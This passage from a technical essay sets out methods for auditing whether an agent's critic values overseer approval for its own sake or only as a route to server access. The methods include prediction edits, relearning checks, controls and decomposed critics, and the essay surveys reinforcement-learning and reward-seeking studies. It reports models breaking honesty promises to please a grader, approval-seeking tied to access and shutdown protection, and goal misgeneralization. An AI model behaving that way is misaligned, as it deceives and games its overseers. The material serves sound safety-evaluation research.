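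A small store of episodes causes the fourth failure, catastrophic forgetting, in which a neural network loses old knowledge as it trains on new data. After Wan and colleagues cleared DreamerV2's stored episodes, it learned the correct reward for T1 but lost its reward predictions for everywhere else. Retraining a world model only on altered episodes of approval could likewise erase the rewards it predicts from access. Approval would then lose its advantage even if the model still linked it to access, and even if the agent had wanted access for a reason the auditor never meant to change. A drop to zero in that advantage would look like a clean result, but the auditor can catch the error by checking that states with access still get their usual predicted rewards.

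### Remedies for forgetting and interference

The last two failure modes are hard to avoid together, because keeping old episodes preserves outdated facts and deleting them destroys useful ones. *Replay Buffer with Local Forgetting for Adapting to Local Environment Changes* (Rahimi-Kalahroudi, Rajendran and colleagues, 2023) presents a way to avoid both. When a new experience arrives, the method discards the oldest stored experience from nearby states and keeps the rest. A separate network, trained early on, identifies nearby states by estimating how few actions separate them.

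With this change, PlaNet and DreamerV2 both passed LoCA, as did a simpler agent called deep Dyna-Q. On Mountain Car, deep Dyna-Q needed only about 30,000 stored experiences, while the best ordinary store held 4.5 million and still failed. DreamerV2 now predicted a reward of about 1 for T1 and still predicted the reward for T2 correctly. These critics and actors could evidently follow a world model once it was correct.

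For DreamerV2, Rahimi-Kalahroudi and colleagues kept the outdated episodes but blanked out their rewards, so that the world model could still learn from the movements in them. An auditor with records of approval could likewise blank out what followed the approval instead of inventing a replacement. But they have only applied their method to changed rewards, in tasks that are easy to explore and take about 25 actions. A prediction edit changes transitions, and they point out that changed transitions would also change the distances between states, so the network that estimates nearness would have to keep learning.

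*Partial Models for Building Adaptive Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Alver, Rahimi-Kalahroudi and Precup, 2024) divides the world model instead. In one version, the agent has a separate model for each region of the environment. In another, which needs fewer resources, the regions share one model but each has its own reward predictor. When T1's reward changes, the agent clears the old data for that region and retrains only that region's predictor. PlaNet and Dreamer adapted much faster this way than with local forgetting. They also passed harder versions of the test, with noisy rewards and, in one case, a slippery zone around T1.

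With a world model divided like this, an auditor could edit the part that deals with approval and leave the others frozen. But the slippery zone is the only changed transition in any of these LoCA experiments, and it had little effect on which target was better. The version that needs less compute also freezes everything except one reward predictor after the change. Its success is therefore weak evidence that a critic would follow an edited link between approval and access.

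### Newer agents

The agents that failed LoCA are now several generations old. As of early December 2026, nobody appears to have published a LoCA test that clearly covers DreamerV3 or a language-model agent. *Continual Reinforcement Learning Is an Integration Problem*, a review from October 2026, notes that the usual evaluations of systems such as Dreamer and MuZero don't show that these systems revise their knowledge as relations in the environment change.

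Some recent experiments do change the environment's rules for DreamerV3. Yang (2026), in *Changepoint-Aware World Models*, trained it to make a simulated figure walk, then suddenly doubled gravity or halved the strength of the motors. When the agent kept its old experience, it never recovered. Cutting the stored experiences from about 150,000 to 10,000 raised its later return from 256 to 459 after the gravity change and from 173 to 467 after the motor change. When gravity rose by only 50%, the ordinary agent recovered to about 900, while the one that discarded its experience reached only about 716. So the third failure mode still affects DreamerV3, at least on this task. But Yang's agents could explore the whole changed environment, so the experiment doesn't test whether what an agent learns in one place changes how it values other places.

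Real robots can also adapt, given time. *Self-adapting Robotic Agents through Online Continual Reinforcement Learning with World Model Feedback* (2026) reports that a DreamerV3-based model car needed about 10,000 steps to adjust to one change in its handling and about 40,000 to move from simulation to reality.

Other designs respond to new rewards much better than to new transitions. Behavioral foundation models learn enough about an environment to pursue a new goal without retraining. Bobrin and Zisman (2025) found in *Zero-Shot Adaptation of Behavioral Foundation Models to Unseen Dynamics* that a leading type fails when the environment's dynamics change. This type is related to the successor representation, whose stored predictions also go out of date after such a change. Adding a component that infers the current dynamics from recent experience increased the model's returns by up to a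 factor of two.

Tests based on experience are harder to use with language-model agents because the agents often don't notice that anything has changed. *AdaExploreBench* (2026) changed hidden rules while agents were exploring them. GPT-6-Luna recognised 13.1% of changes that replaced one factor in a rule with another, and 1.6% of changes that reversed a factor's direction. The best of the six models, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, recognised 49.2% and 19.6%. This raises the same doubt as the agent that kept responding to a useless key. Rewriting the predicted text that a critic reads avoids this doubt.

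### Letting a copy of the critic relearn

An auditor who suspects a stored value doesn't have to wait for the agent to adapt in its environment. Dreamer's critic learns largely from rollouts, so a copy of it can learn from rollouts of the edited model. The relearning check has four steps:

1. Freeze the edited world model, including the part that predicts reward, and freeze the actor.
2. Train a copy of the critic on rollouts from the edited model, starting from stored states with and without approval.
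3. Train a second copy for the same number of updates on rollouts from the unedited model.
4. Compare approval's advantage in the two copies.

The second copy shows how far the critic's scores would have drifted without the edit. Some versions of Dreamer also train the critic on recorded episodes. The auditor has to switch that off in both copies, because approval still leads to access in those episodes.

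Suppose that each update moves the advantage a tenth of the way towards the one that the rollouts support. If the advantage starts at $A_0$ and the rollouts support $A^*$, then after $n$ updates it is

$$A_n = A^* + 0.9^n\,(A_0 - A^*)$$

When the edit makes access equally likely with and without approval, $A^*$ is just the reward for approval itself, provided that approval brings no other benefits:

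| Updates | Stored 6.3, no terminal value | Stored 6.3 and a terminal value of 2 | Terminal value of 6.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6.3 | 8.3 | 6.3 |
| 7 | 3.01 | 5.01 | 6.3 |
| 22 | 0.62 | 2.62 | 6.3 |
| 44 | 0.06 | 2.06 | 6.3 |

The first and last agents look identical just after the edit, and relearning separates them. The middle agent settles at 2. A real network won't follow the formula exactly, so the auditor should continue until the scores stop changing, not for a set number of updates. Relearning takes longer if access arrives beyond the end of a rollout (15 steps in one recent DreamerV3 experiment), because the change also has to pass back through the critic's scores for the states in between. Setting both probabilities to 0.45 has an advantage here over 0.1, because access keeps appearing in the rollouts and the critic is less likely to forget its value.

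The closest precedent is *Reward-Free Continual Adaptation for Resilient Space Robots* (Orsula, Olivares-Mendez and Martinez, 2026). Orsula et al. trained DreamerV3 agents to control simulated space robots, then damaged the robots by locking a rover's wheel, disabling three of a spacecraft's thrusters or bending a screwdriver's mounting by 15 degrees. They froze the reward predictor, updated only the part of the world model that predicts transitions, and retrained the actor and critic entirely on rollouts. The agents partly recovered without receiving any new rewards, so changed transitions alone can alter what this kind of agent learns to do.

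Their performance then declined, especially in the spacecraft and screwdriver tasks. Orsula and colleagues think the latent states had drifted away from those on which the reward predictor was trained. A prediction edit could cause the same problem immediately if it produced latent states to which the reward predictor assigned the wrong rewards. The critic would then learn from those errors. Before relearning begins, the auditor should decode some edited rollouts and check that familiar events still get their usual predicted reward.

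The actor stays frozen because retraining it can fail and even damage other skills. Nijjer (2026), in *The World Model Remembers, the Actor Forgets*, trained DreamerV3 on a series of small grid tasks while keeping all its old experience. The agent largely lost one of its skills, but its world model still predicted the rewards for that task and its critic still gave the right states high values. Nijjer then froze the world model and retrained the actor on rollouts in the standard way for 20,000 updates, which failed in all three runs. In one run, success rose to 0.84 and then fell to 0.38. In another, it fell to 0 and a different skill was damaged. Training the actor to imitate its own best imagined attempts worked in all three runs.

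An auditor who judged that agent by its behaviour would have concluded that it no longer valued the task, and the critic's scores would have contradicted this. Nijjer's result also makes a failed LoCA test weaker evidence of an unresponsive critic, although when DreamerV2 failed, its predicted rewards were themselves wrong. The drawback of freezing the actor is that the critic then learns what approval is worth to an agent that keeps its old habits. The auditor could retrain the actor in a separate copy to see how much those habits matter.

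A serious objection to the whole check is that relearning shows what the reward function supports, or more precisely what the agent's predictions of reward support, and this may differ from what the critic values now. An agent with a stored advantage of 6.3 will work for approval. The copy whose advantage has fallen to 0.06 is a different agent, and its indifference to approval doesn't change how strongly the original pursues it.

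The difference can also go the other way. If an auditor trained a copy of Byrnes's critic on imagined doses of cocaine and their predicted rewards, the copy would learn to assign a high value to a drug that leaves Byrnes almost indifferent. The auditor would have created the value that the check was supposed to detect. Similarly, an agent's reward function might reward approval even though its critic has rarely encountered it. Relearning could then raise approval's advantage from almost nothing to 2.

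The relearned score also doesn't predict what the agent will come to value after deployment. If the agent's weights stay fixed, its critic will never relearn anything. If the agent keeps learning in the real environment, approval will still lead to access 80% of the time, so experience will keep renewing the 6.3 that the check removed.

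## Running the test and reading the result

A full prediction-edit test has nine steps, most of which researchers have tried separately.

1. Write down the possible reasons why the agent values approval, and the valuation that each one predicts after the edit.
2. Choose pairs of scenarios that differ only in whether the overseer approves.
3. Record the critic's valuation of each scenario, along with the predicted chance of access.
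4. Edit the world model so that approval no longer changes that chance.
5. Confirm that the prediction has changed.
6. Check that the agent's other beliefs are still coherent.
7. Record the critic's valuations again.
8. Repeat the measurements with control edits.
9. Undo the edit and measure once more.

The auditor should finish adjusting the edit before reading the critic's valuation in step 7. Someone who watches the valuation while adjusting the edit may stop when the result looks right, even if the edit doesn't work as intended.

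### Hypotheses, scenarios and baseline

Two explanations of an agent's behaviour can make the same predictions until someone intervenes. *Causal Analysis of Agent Behavior for AI Safety* (Déletang, Grau-Moya and colleagues at DeepMind, 2020) demonstrated this with two agents that looked for a reward pill at one end of a T-shaped maze. During the first agent's training, the pill was always on the left when the floor was sand and on the right when it was grass. The second agent trained on every combination of floor and pill position. When the floor and pill matched as they had in the first agent's training, both agents went to the correct end at least 98% of the time. The researchers then moved the pill to the other end in a random selection of runs, without changing the floor. The first agent kept following the floor, so it found the pill in about half of all runs, while the second still almost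 always found it.

In an agent's history, approval and access may be as closely linked as the pill and the floor were. Déletang and colleagues recommend exploring the agent's behaviour first, then building one causal model that contains every hypothesis, before running the deciding experiments. The worked example already gives the predictions for the approval test. The auditor should add the hypothesis that the edit fails, which predicts no change, as the stored-value hypothesis does.

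Another of their experiments is close to the approval case. Two agents had to reach a reward behind a door that was sometimes closed and could be opened with a key. Both took the key almost every time the door was closed. When the door was open, one took the key 51% of the time and the other 99.6%. The second agent had trained only with closed doors, so it had never been in a situation where the key was useless. Its behaviour is equally consistent with a habit and a terminal value for keys. Déletang and colleagues changed only the environment and the agents' actions, but they note that an experimenter could also change an agent's internal state, as a prediction edit does.

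The paired scenarios should have the same task, quality of work and stage of the project. The auditor should also leave out scenarios where the agent could easily get access some other way, because approval would matter less there from the start.

Measuring the baseline includes finding out how much the valuation varies by chance. Suppose the auditor sets the chance of access to 0.1 both with and without approval, and scores 100 rollouts of each kind. A rollout is worth 9 more if access arrives, so the measured advantage has a standard error of about 0.38. A terminal value of 2 would stand out clearly, but one of 0.5 would not. Reducing the error to 0.1 would take about 1,500 rollouts of each kind.

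Using the same random numbers for both scenarios in a pair can reduce the work. Once the two chances are equal, access arrives in the same rollouts with and without approval, so the subtraction removes the effect of access. The simulator that Déletang and colleagues used can do this because it can rewind a run, change one thing and continue with the same random seed.

### Confirming that the prediction changed

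An auditor who edits a latent state by moving it along a probe's direction can't use the same probe to confirm the edit. The move itself changes the probe's reading, even if the new value has no effect on the world model's later predictions. *The Intervention Gap in Latent World Models* (2026) separately tests what one can decode from the latent state and whether that information propagates. The auditor should therefore check later steps of the rollout. If the agent is still writing to the server three steps after approval, the edit has failed regardless of the probe's reading.

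Rules about what can and can't happen help with this step and with the coherence checks. *Beyond Value* (Lam, Tabatabai and colleagues, 2022) used such rules to test an agent that plays a strategy game by searching through predicted future states. It adapted a method for testing language software, in which people write general rules and a program finds every case that breaks them. Some rules covered a single predicted state, such as a rule against having soldiers without a building that could have produced them. Others covered the change from one state to the next, or symmetries such as swapping the top and bottom halves of the map.

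The agent won 80–90% of its games against opponents that did not plan with a model, yet many of its predictions were impossible. A base can never regain health in this game, but in 26,540 of the 103,520 transitions the agent predicted during one loss, an enemy base gained more than 5 points of health.

An unedited world model may therefore already break many rules, so the auditor should count violations before and after the edit and attribute only the increase to the edit. For the approval test, one rule could be that nobody writes to the server without permission, and another that swapping the names of two equally senior overseers doesn't change the predicted chance of access. The rules also need checking. Seven graduate students wrote 126 rules for Lam and colleagues after a half-hour tutorial, and 16 were wrong about the game. The method requires predictions that people can read, so it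 suits a world model that writes text but not one like MuZero's.

### The closest published measurement

The experiment most like step 7 is in *Visualizing the World Model in an Agent's Value Function*, a Crafter study from October 2026 that altered the agent's observations rather than its predictions. In Crafter, the agent gets a reward of 1 the first time it completes each of 22 achievements. It also gains 0.1 for each point of health it gains and loses 0.1 for each point it loses.

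The researchers froze the trained agent, recorded 10,000 episodes and took states from them. They counted a success whenever the critic's scores ranked altered versions of a state in the order the game's rules implied.

The diamond test started from the moment before the agent collected its first diamond. It used four versions of that moment, with and without the diamond and with and without the iron pickaxe needed to mine it. The version with both should score highest. The test excluded states in which the agent was carrying the materials for a new pickaxe, because the agent could have made one. In the matching test for iron, this exclusion removed 3,281 states, a third of the total.

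| Version that should score highest | States tested | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Diamond and iron pickaxe, out of four combinations | 3,483 | 95.61% |
| Iron and stone pickaxe, out of four combinations | 6,567 | 87.67% |
| Ripe plant, compared with unripe plant | 1,883 | 99.31% |

Random scores would succeed 25% of the time in the first two tests and 50% of the time in the third, so the plant result's lead over the others is smaller than it looks. All three results are still strong evidence that the critic had learned when each thing was useful.

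The approval test needs the size of the differences between scores, which an ordering test ignores. Before the edit, an agent that wants approval only as a means and an agent that also values it terminally both score approval above its absence. They differ after the edit, when this advantage falls to 0 for the first agent and to 2 for the second.

The study also shows how hard it is to remove something without adding something else. To remove a diamond, the researchers replaced it with stone. Stone blocks the way as a diamond does, but the agent can mine it, so it isn't neutral. An auditor who removes access from a prediction likewise has to put something in its place, and the critic will score that too.

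### When a lower score doesn't mean a lower worth

Another result from Crafter shows why a fall in valuation needs careful interpretation. The researchers took observations from one-fifth and four-fifths of the way through each episode and swapped only the agent's inventories. The late inventory lowered the critic's score for both observations in 89.1% of the 10,000 episodes.

A fuller inventory doesn't necessarily raise the score, even though tools and materials are useful in Crafter. Each achievement gives a reward only once, and the agent has no memory of what it has already done, so the critic apparently uses a full inventory as a sign that the agent has already collected most of the rewards. A state with stone and a wood pickaxe tended to score lower than the same state without the pickaxe, although the agent needs a pickaxe to collect stone.

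The agent's behaviour fits this explanation. It ended 69% of its episodes by walking into lava, which carried no penalty, whereas staying alive risked losing health. In 72% of those episodes, the critic's score just before the agent entered the lava was negative. When the researchers trained another agent with a penalty of 2 for dying, the behaviour disappeared.

A prediction edit could lower a valuation for reasons unrelated to the value being tested. Suppose the auditor replaces the message granting access with a notice that the project has closed. The critic may lower its score because closed projects bring no more reward, even if the agent never valued access. The auditor can remove most of this effect by using the same notice with and without approval and subtracting one valuation from the other.

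Subtraction doesn't help when approval itself is associated with how much reward remains. If overseers usually approve work at the end of a project, the critic may predict that little reward will follow approval. If this lowers the score by 1, an agent that places a terminal value of 2 on approval will show an advantage of only 1 after the edit. The auditor can check for this by moving approval to the start or middle of a project and seeing whether the advantage grows.

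The agent's actions may also conflict with the critic's scores. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained an agent to collect a coin that always lay beside a wall at the right-hand end of a game level. Its critic learned to score the end of the level highly, and the presence of the coin made no discernible difference. When the researchers let the agent walk through the wall, it kept going right all 114 times it reached the wall, although the critic's score was highest just before it. An auditor should therefore record both the agent's chosen action and the critic's score, and report them separately.

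### Controls

The auditor needs to check how the edit affects things whose roles are already known. One could be a temporary login code, which is useful only as a means of starting a job. Removing the prediction that the code works should bring its value close to zero. The other could be something rewarded directly, such as passing a test that the reward function rewards. When the auditor edits what the agent expects to happen after it passes, passing should keep the value of its own reward. If the login code keeps its value, either the edit isn't reaching the critic or the critic has stored the value. If passing the test loses the value of its own reward, the edit is lowering scores for some other reason.

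An experimenter can easily be wrong about what an agent treats as only a means. In another experiment, Langosco and colleagues rewarded an agent for opening chests, but never for collecting the keys it needed to open them. Each chest used up one key. The agent trained in mazes with twice as many chests as keys. In mazes with twice as many keys as chests, it went out of its way to collect every key before opening the last chest, though half of the keys were useless.

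Language-model agents can behave similarly. The agent in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* still picked up the useless key in 17% of runs after the researchers removed the door. When it could choose between two paths, it picked up the key in 67.3% of runs.

A safer control is to train small agents whose goals are known. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) uses the same game with two reward functions, one for chests only and one for both chests and keys. An auditor could train one agent on each, remove the prediction that keys open chests, and check that keys lose their value only for the first agent. The training should include mazes with many more keys than chests, because the two goals require much the same behaviour when keys are scarce.

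*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) shows how much such a check can matter. The researchers, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, wanted to know whether language models do what they believe is rewarded by a grader, the automated process that scores their answers. They trained models on documents that changed this belief and then measured their behaviour. To validate the method, they first trained models to please a known authority, such as the grader, the users or OpenAI's leadership.

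The researchers' first version of the method failed this check because the models' behaviour changed by about the same amount whichever authority the documents described. For example, a model trained to please OpenAI's leadership read that EU law required a certain coding style, and concluded that the leadership must want it too. The researchers might have trusted the result if they had not tested models whose goals they knew. The final version gives two authorities opposite preferences, and on short coding tasks it correctly identified which authority each model had learned to please.

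The auditor should also make several edits to irrelevant beliefs, such as which archive stores the report, to measure the effect of editing itself. If 20 such edits change approval's advantage by amounts between −0.4 and 0.4, a change of 0.3 after the real edit isn't evidence about what the critic values. When the edit acts on activations that the critic also reads, the auditor needs the stricter matched control as well.

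### Opposite edits and graded edits

Højmark and colleagues also trained pairs of models on documents that stated opposite beliefs. In one test, a model had promised to be honest but could complete a coding task only by breaking the promise. They used two versions of OpenAI's o3 model, from early and late in a training run that focused on capabilities and included no safety training. The late version broke its promise 87% of the time when the documents said the grader rewarded finishing the task, and 9% when they said it rewarded honesty. For the early version, the rates were 40% and 24%.

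For the early version, both figures were well below the rate before any document training. The researchers suspect that documents about honesty made the model more honest, whichever belief they taught. Comparing the two trained models with each other largely removes this effect, whereas comparing either one only with the original would have mixed it with the effect of the belief.

An auditor could copy this design by editing two copies of the agent. In the first, access follows approval with probability 0.8 and its absence with probability 0.1. In the second, the two probabilities are reversed, perhaps because agents whose work falls short get access to the server to correct it. The worked example then gives these advantages:

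| Agent | First copy | Second copy | Half the difference | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approval is only a means | 6.3 | −6.3 | 6.3 | 0 |
| Approval is a means and has a terminal value of 2 | 8.3 | −4.3 | 6.3 | 2 |
| The critic has stored the 6.3 | 6.3 | 6.3 | 0 | 6.3 |

Half the difference measures how much approval is worth as a means to access, and the average measures the rest of its value. If the editing itself lowers the value of approval by 1 in both copies, the difference stays the same but the average falls by 1. The irrelevant edits show how much to add back to the average.

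The approval test addresses a different question from that of Højmark and colleagues because it changes what the world model predicts approval will bring. They changed the model's beliefs about what earns the grader's approval, and they acknowledge that their measure doesn't separate a model that wants approval for its own sake from one that wants it for some further purpose.

Grading the strength of the edit provides another check. If $p$ is the chance of access after approval, and the chance without approval stays at 0.1, the advantage should be

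$$A(p) = r_A + 9\,(p - 0.1)$$

For an agent that wants approval only as a means, lowering $p$ from 0.8 to 0.6, 0.4, 0.2 and 0.1 should lower the advantage from 6.3 to 4.5, 2.7, 0.9 and 0. The slope shows how much the agent values access, and the advantage at 0.1 is what remains without it. The auditor should use the chance of access measured in the edited rollouts, because an edit intended to lower it to 0.2 may only lower it to 0.4. If the valuation hardly changes and then collapses at the strongest edit, the edit has probably disrupted the network.

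When a critic outputs a probability of success, as some language-model critics do, equal changes in the score can mean different things. A fall from 0.98 to 0.95 cuts the odds of success from 49:1 to 19:1, while a fall from 0.55 to 0.52 cuts them only from about 1.2:1 to 1.1:1. Højmark and colleagues report their coding results in log-odds (the logarithm of the odds) for this reason, and the auditor could report the change in both probability and log-odds.

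### Cutting the benefits one at a time

Approval may bring benefits other than access. The auditor can look for them by comparing rollouts with and without approval and listing the events whose frequency differs. Any listed event that the critic scores well above or below zero could contribute to the score it gives approval.

The earlier example had two such routes, with access adding 6.3 to approval's advantage and protection from shutdown adding 2.7. Cutting access alone should leave an advantage of 2.7, cutting protection alone should leave 6.3, and cutting both should leave 0. The auditor should make all three edits, because the benefits may overlap. If access also lets the agent back up its work, for instance, shutdown may matter less to an agent with access. Cutting protection would then reduce approval's advantage only a little while the agent still expected access, but a lot once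 access had also been cut.

Each route needs its own coherence check, and each additional edit moves the world model further from what it learned in training. So it makes sense to start with the route that seems most valuable and stop when the remaining routes are too small to change the conclusion.

### What each result could mean

| Approval's advantage after the edit | Possible explanations | Next check |
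|---|---|---|
| Falls to about 0 | The agent valued approval only for access. The edit lowered the score directly, or erased the value of access. | Check that something rewarded directly keeps its value and that access still scores 10. |
| Falls part of the way | Approval also has a terminal value, a stored value or other benefits. The edit was too weak. | Make graded edits, cut the next route, then let a copy of the critic relearn. |
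| Does not change | Approval is an end in itself, or its value is stored. The edit did not reach the critic, or the agent never linked approval to access. | Make the same edit to a known means. If that loses its value, let a copy of the critic relearn. |
| Rises | Access had unwelcome consequences, or told the critic that little reward remained. The replacement is attractive. | Have the critic score access and its replacement separately. |
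| Changes erratically between scenarios or strengths | There were too few rollouts, the beliefs are incoherent or the activations are abnormal. The value of approval may really depend on the situation. | Use more rollouts and a smaller edit, then compare with a patch from a natural run. |

A rise in the advantage can be informative, even though it may look like a mistake. Suppose the agent gives approval a terminal value of 2 and values access at −3 because it brings tedious duties. The advantage before the edit is then $2 - 0.9 \times 0.7 \times 3 = 0.11$, and an auditor might conclude that the agent hardly cares about approval. Removing access raises the advantage to 2, which shows that the agent wants approval despite the duties that come with access.

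If nothing changes, the auditor should first check the edited rollouts to rule out a failed edit. This takes little effort and needs no judgement about what the agent values. With a critic like Dreamer's, the auditor should read the training target rather than the score, because the score won't change immediately.

### Undoing the edit

Reloading a saved copy of the agent should reproduce the original valuation exactly if the inputs and random numbers are the same. If it doesn't, something in the measurement has changed, perhaps a prompt or a software setting, and the earlier comparison is unreliable.

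A more revealing check is to keep the edited agent and restore only the prediction. For a language-model agent, the auditor would put back the sentence granting access and have the critic score the prediction again. If approval's advantage returns to its original 6.3, the change came from the predicted access. If it rises from 0 to only 4, the editing has also changed something else, such as what the agent thinks of its overseers or how much it values access.

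### A separate critic for each drive

Byrnes has proposed a way to learn about an agent's motives without editing anything. An agent's reward often combines several drives, such as curiosity, obedience to norms and concern for other people. Byrnes suggests training a separate critic for each drive's share of the reward and adding their scores when the agent compares plans. The agent would choose as before, but an auditor could see how much each drive contributed to a plan's score, even if nobody understood the plan or the reward was many steps away. Byrnes expects this to add little computation, perhaps a few per cent.

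MacGlashan, Archer and colleagues (2022), in *Value Function Decomposition for Iterative Design of Reinforcement Learning Agents*, built a working version at Sony AI. When the total reward is a weighted sum of parts, the value of taking action $a$ in situation $s$ is the same weighted sum of separate values:

$$Q(s,a) = \sum_i w_i\, Q_i(s,a)$$

In a spacecraft-landing game, for example, one network gives separate scores for landing safely, crashing, using fuel and staying upright. The simplest version learned noticeably worse than an ordinary agent, but after two changes to the training method, it did slightly better on average across eight environments.

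Suppose the reward function in the worked example gives a reward of 2 for approval and 10 for access. The approval critic would contribute 2 to approval's advantage and the access critic 6.3. The auditor would have the answer immediately, without finding a latent state or planting a false belief. The auditor could also set the weight on access to 0 and see how much of the advantage remained, a quick form of outcome devaluation.

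Separate critics divide value by the kind of reward it comes from, not into ends and means. Suppose access helps the agent do better work, which earns further approval worth 1 today. The approval critic would then contribute 3, including 1 that comes from access and that a prediction edit would remove. If the reward function has only one part, as when a single grader scores a language model's work, value can't be divided this way.

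Each separate critic can also hold stored values, so if approval stopped bringing access, the access critic might keep contributing 6.3 until it relearned. Engineers also have to build the critics in from the start. An auditor could train new ones afterwards on records of each kind of reward, but these critics would measure what the agent's behaviour earns, which may differ from what its original critic values. Byrnes also points out that, for a very powerful AI, the question of whether these scores can be trusted is essentially the same as the question of whether the AI has learned the goals its designers intended.

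A large score doesn't always affect the agent's choices. MacGlashan and colleagues measure the influence of one part of the value estimate by removing it and seeing how much the preferred action changes. A part that contributes a lot of value has little influence if the agent would receive that value whatever it did. For example, an agent might value approval highly but expect its overseers to approve of almost anything, in which case approval would explain little of what it does.

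If an agent already has separate critics, the auditor can compare their contributions before and after a prediction edit. Removing the predicted access that approval brings should reduce the access critic's contribution from 6.3 to 0 and leave the approval critic's at 2. If the approval critic's contribution falls too, either access was helping the agent win later approval, or the edit has changed how the agent sees approval itself. The auditor can tell which by counting how often later approval appears in the rollouts before and after the edit.
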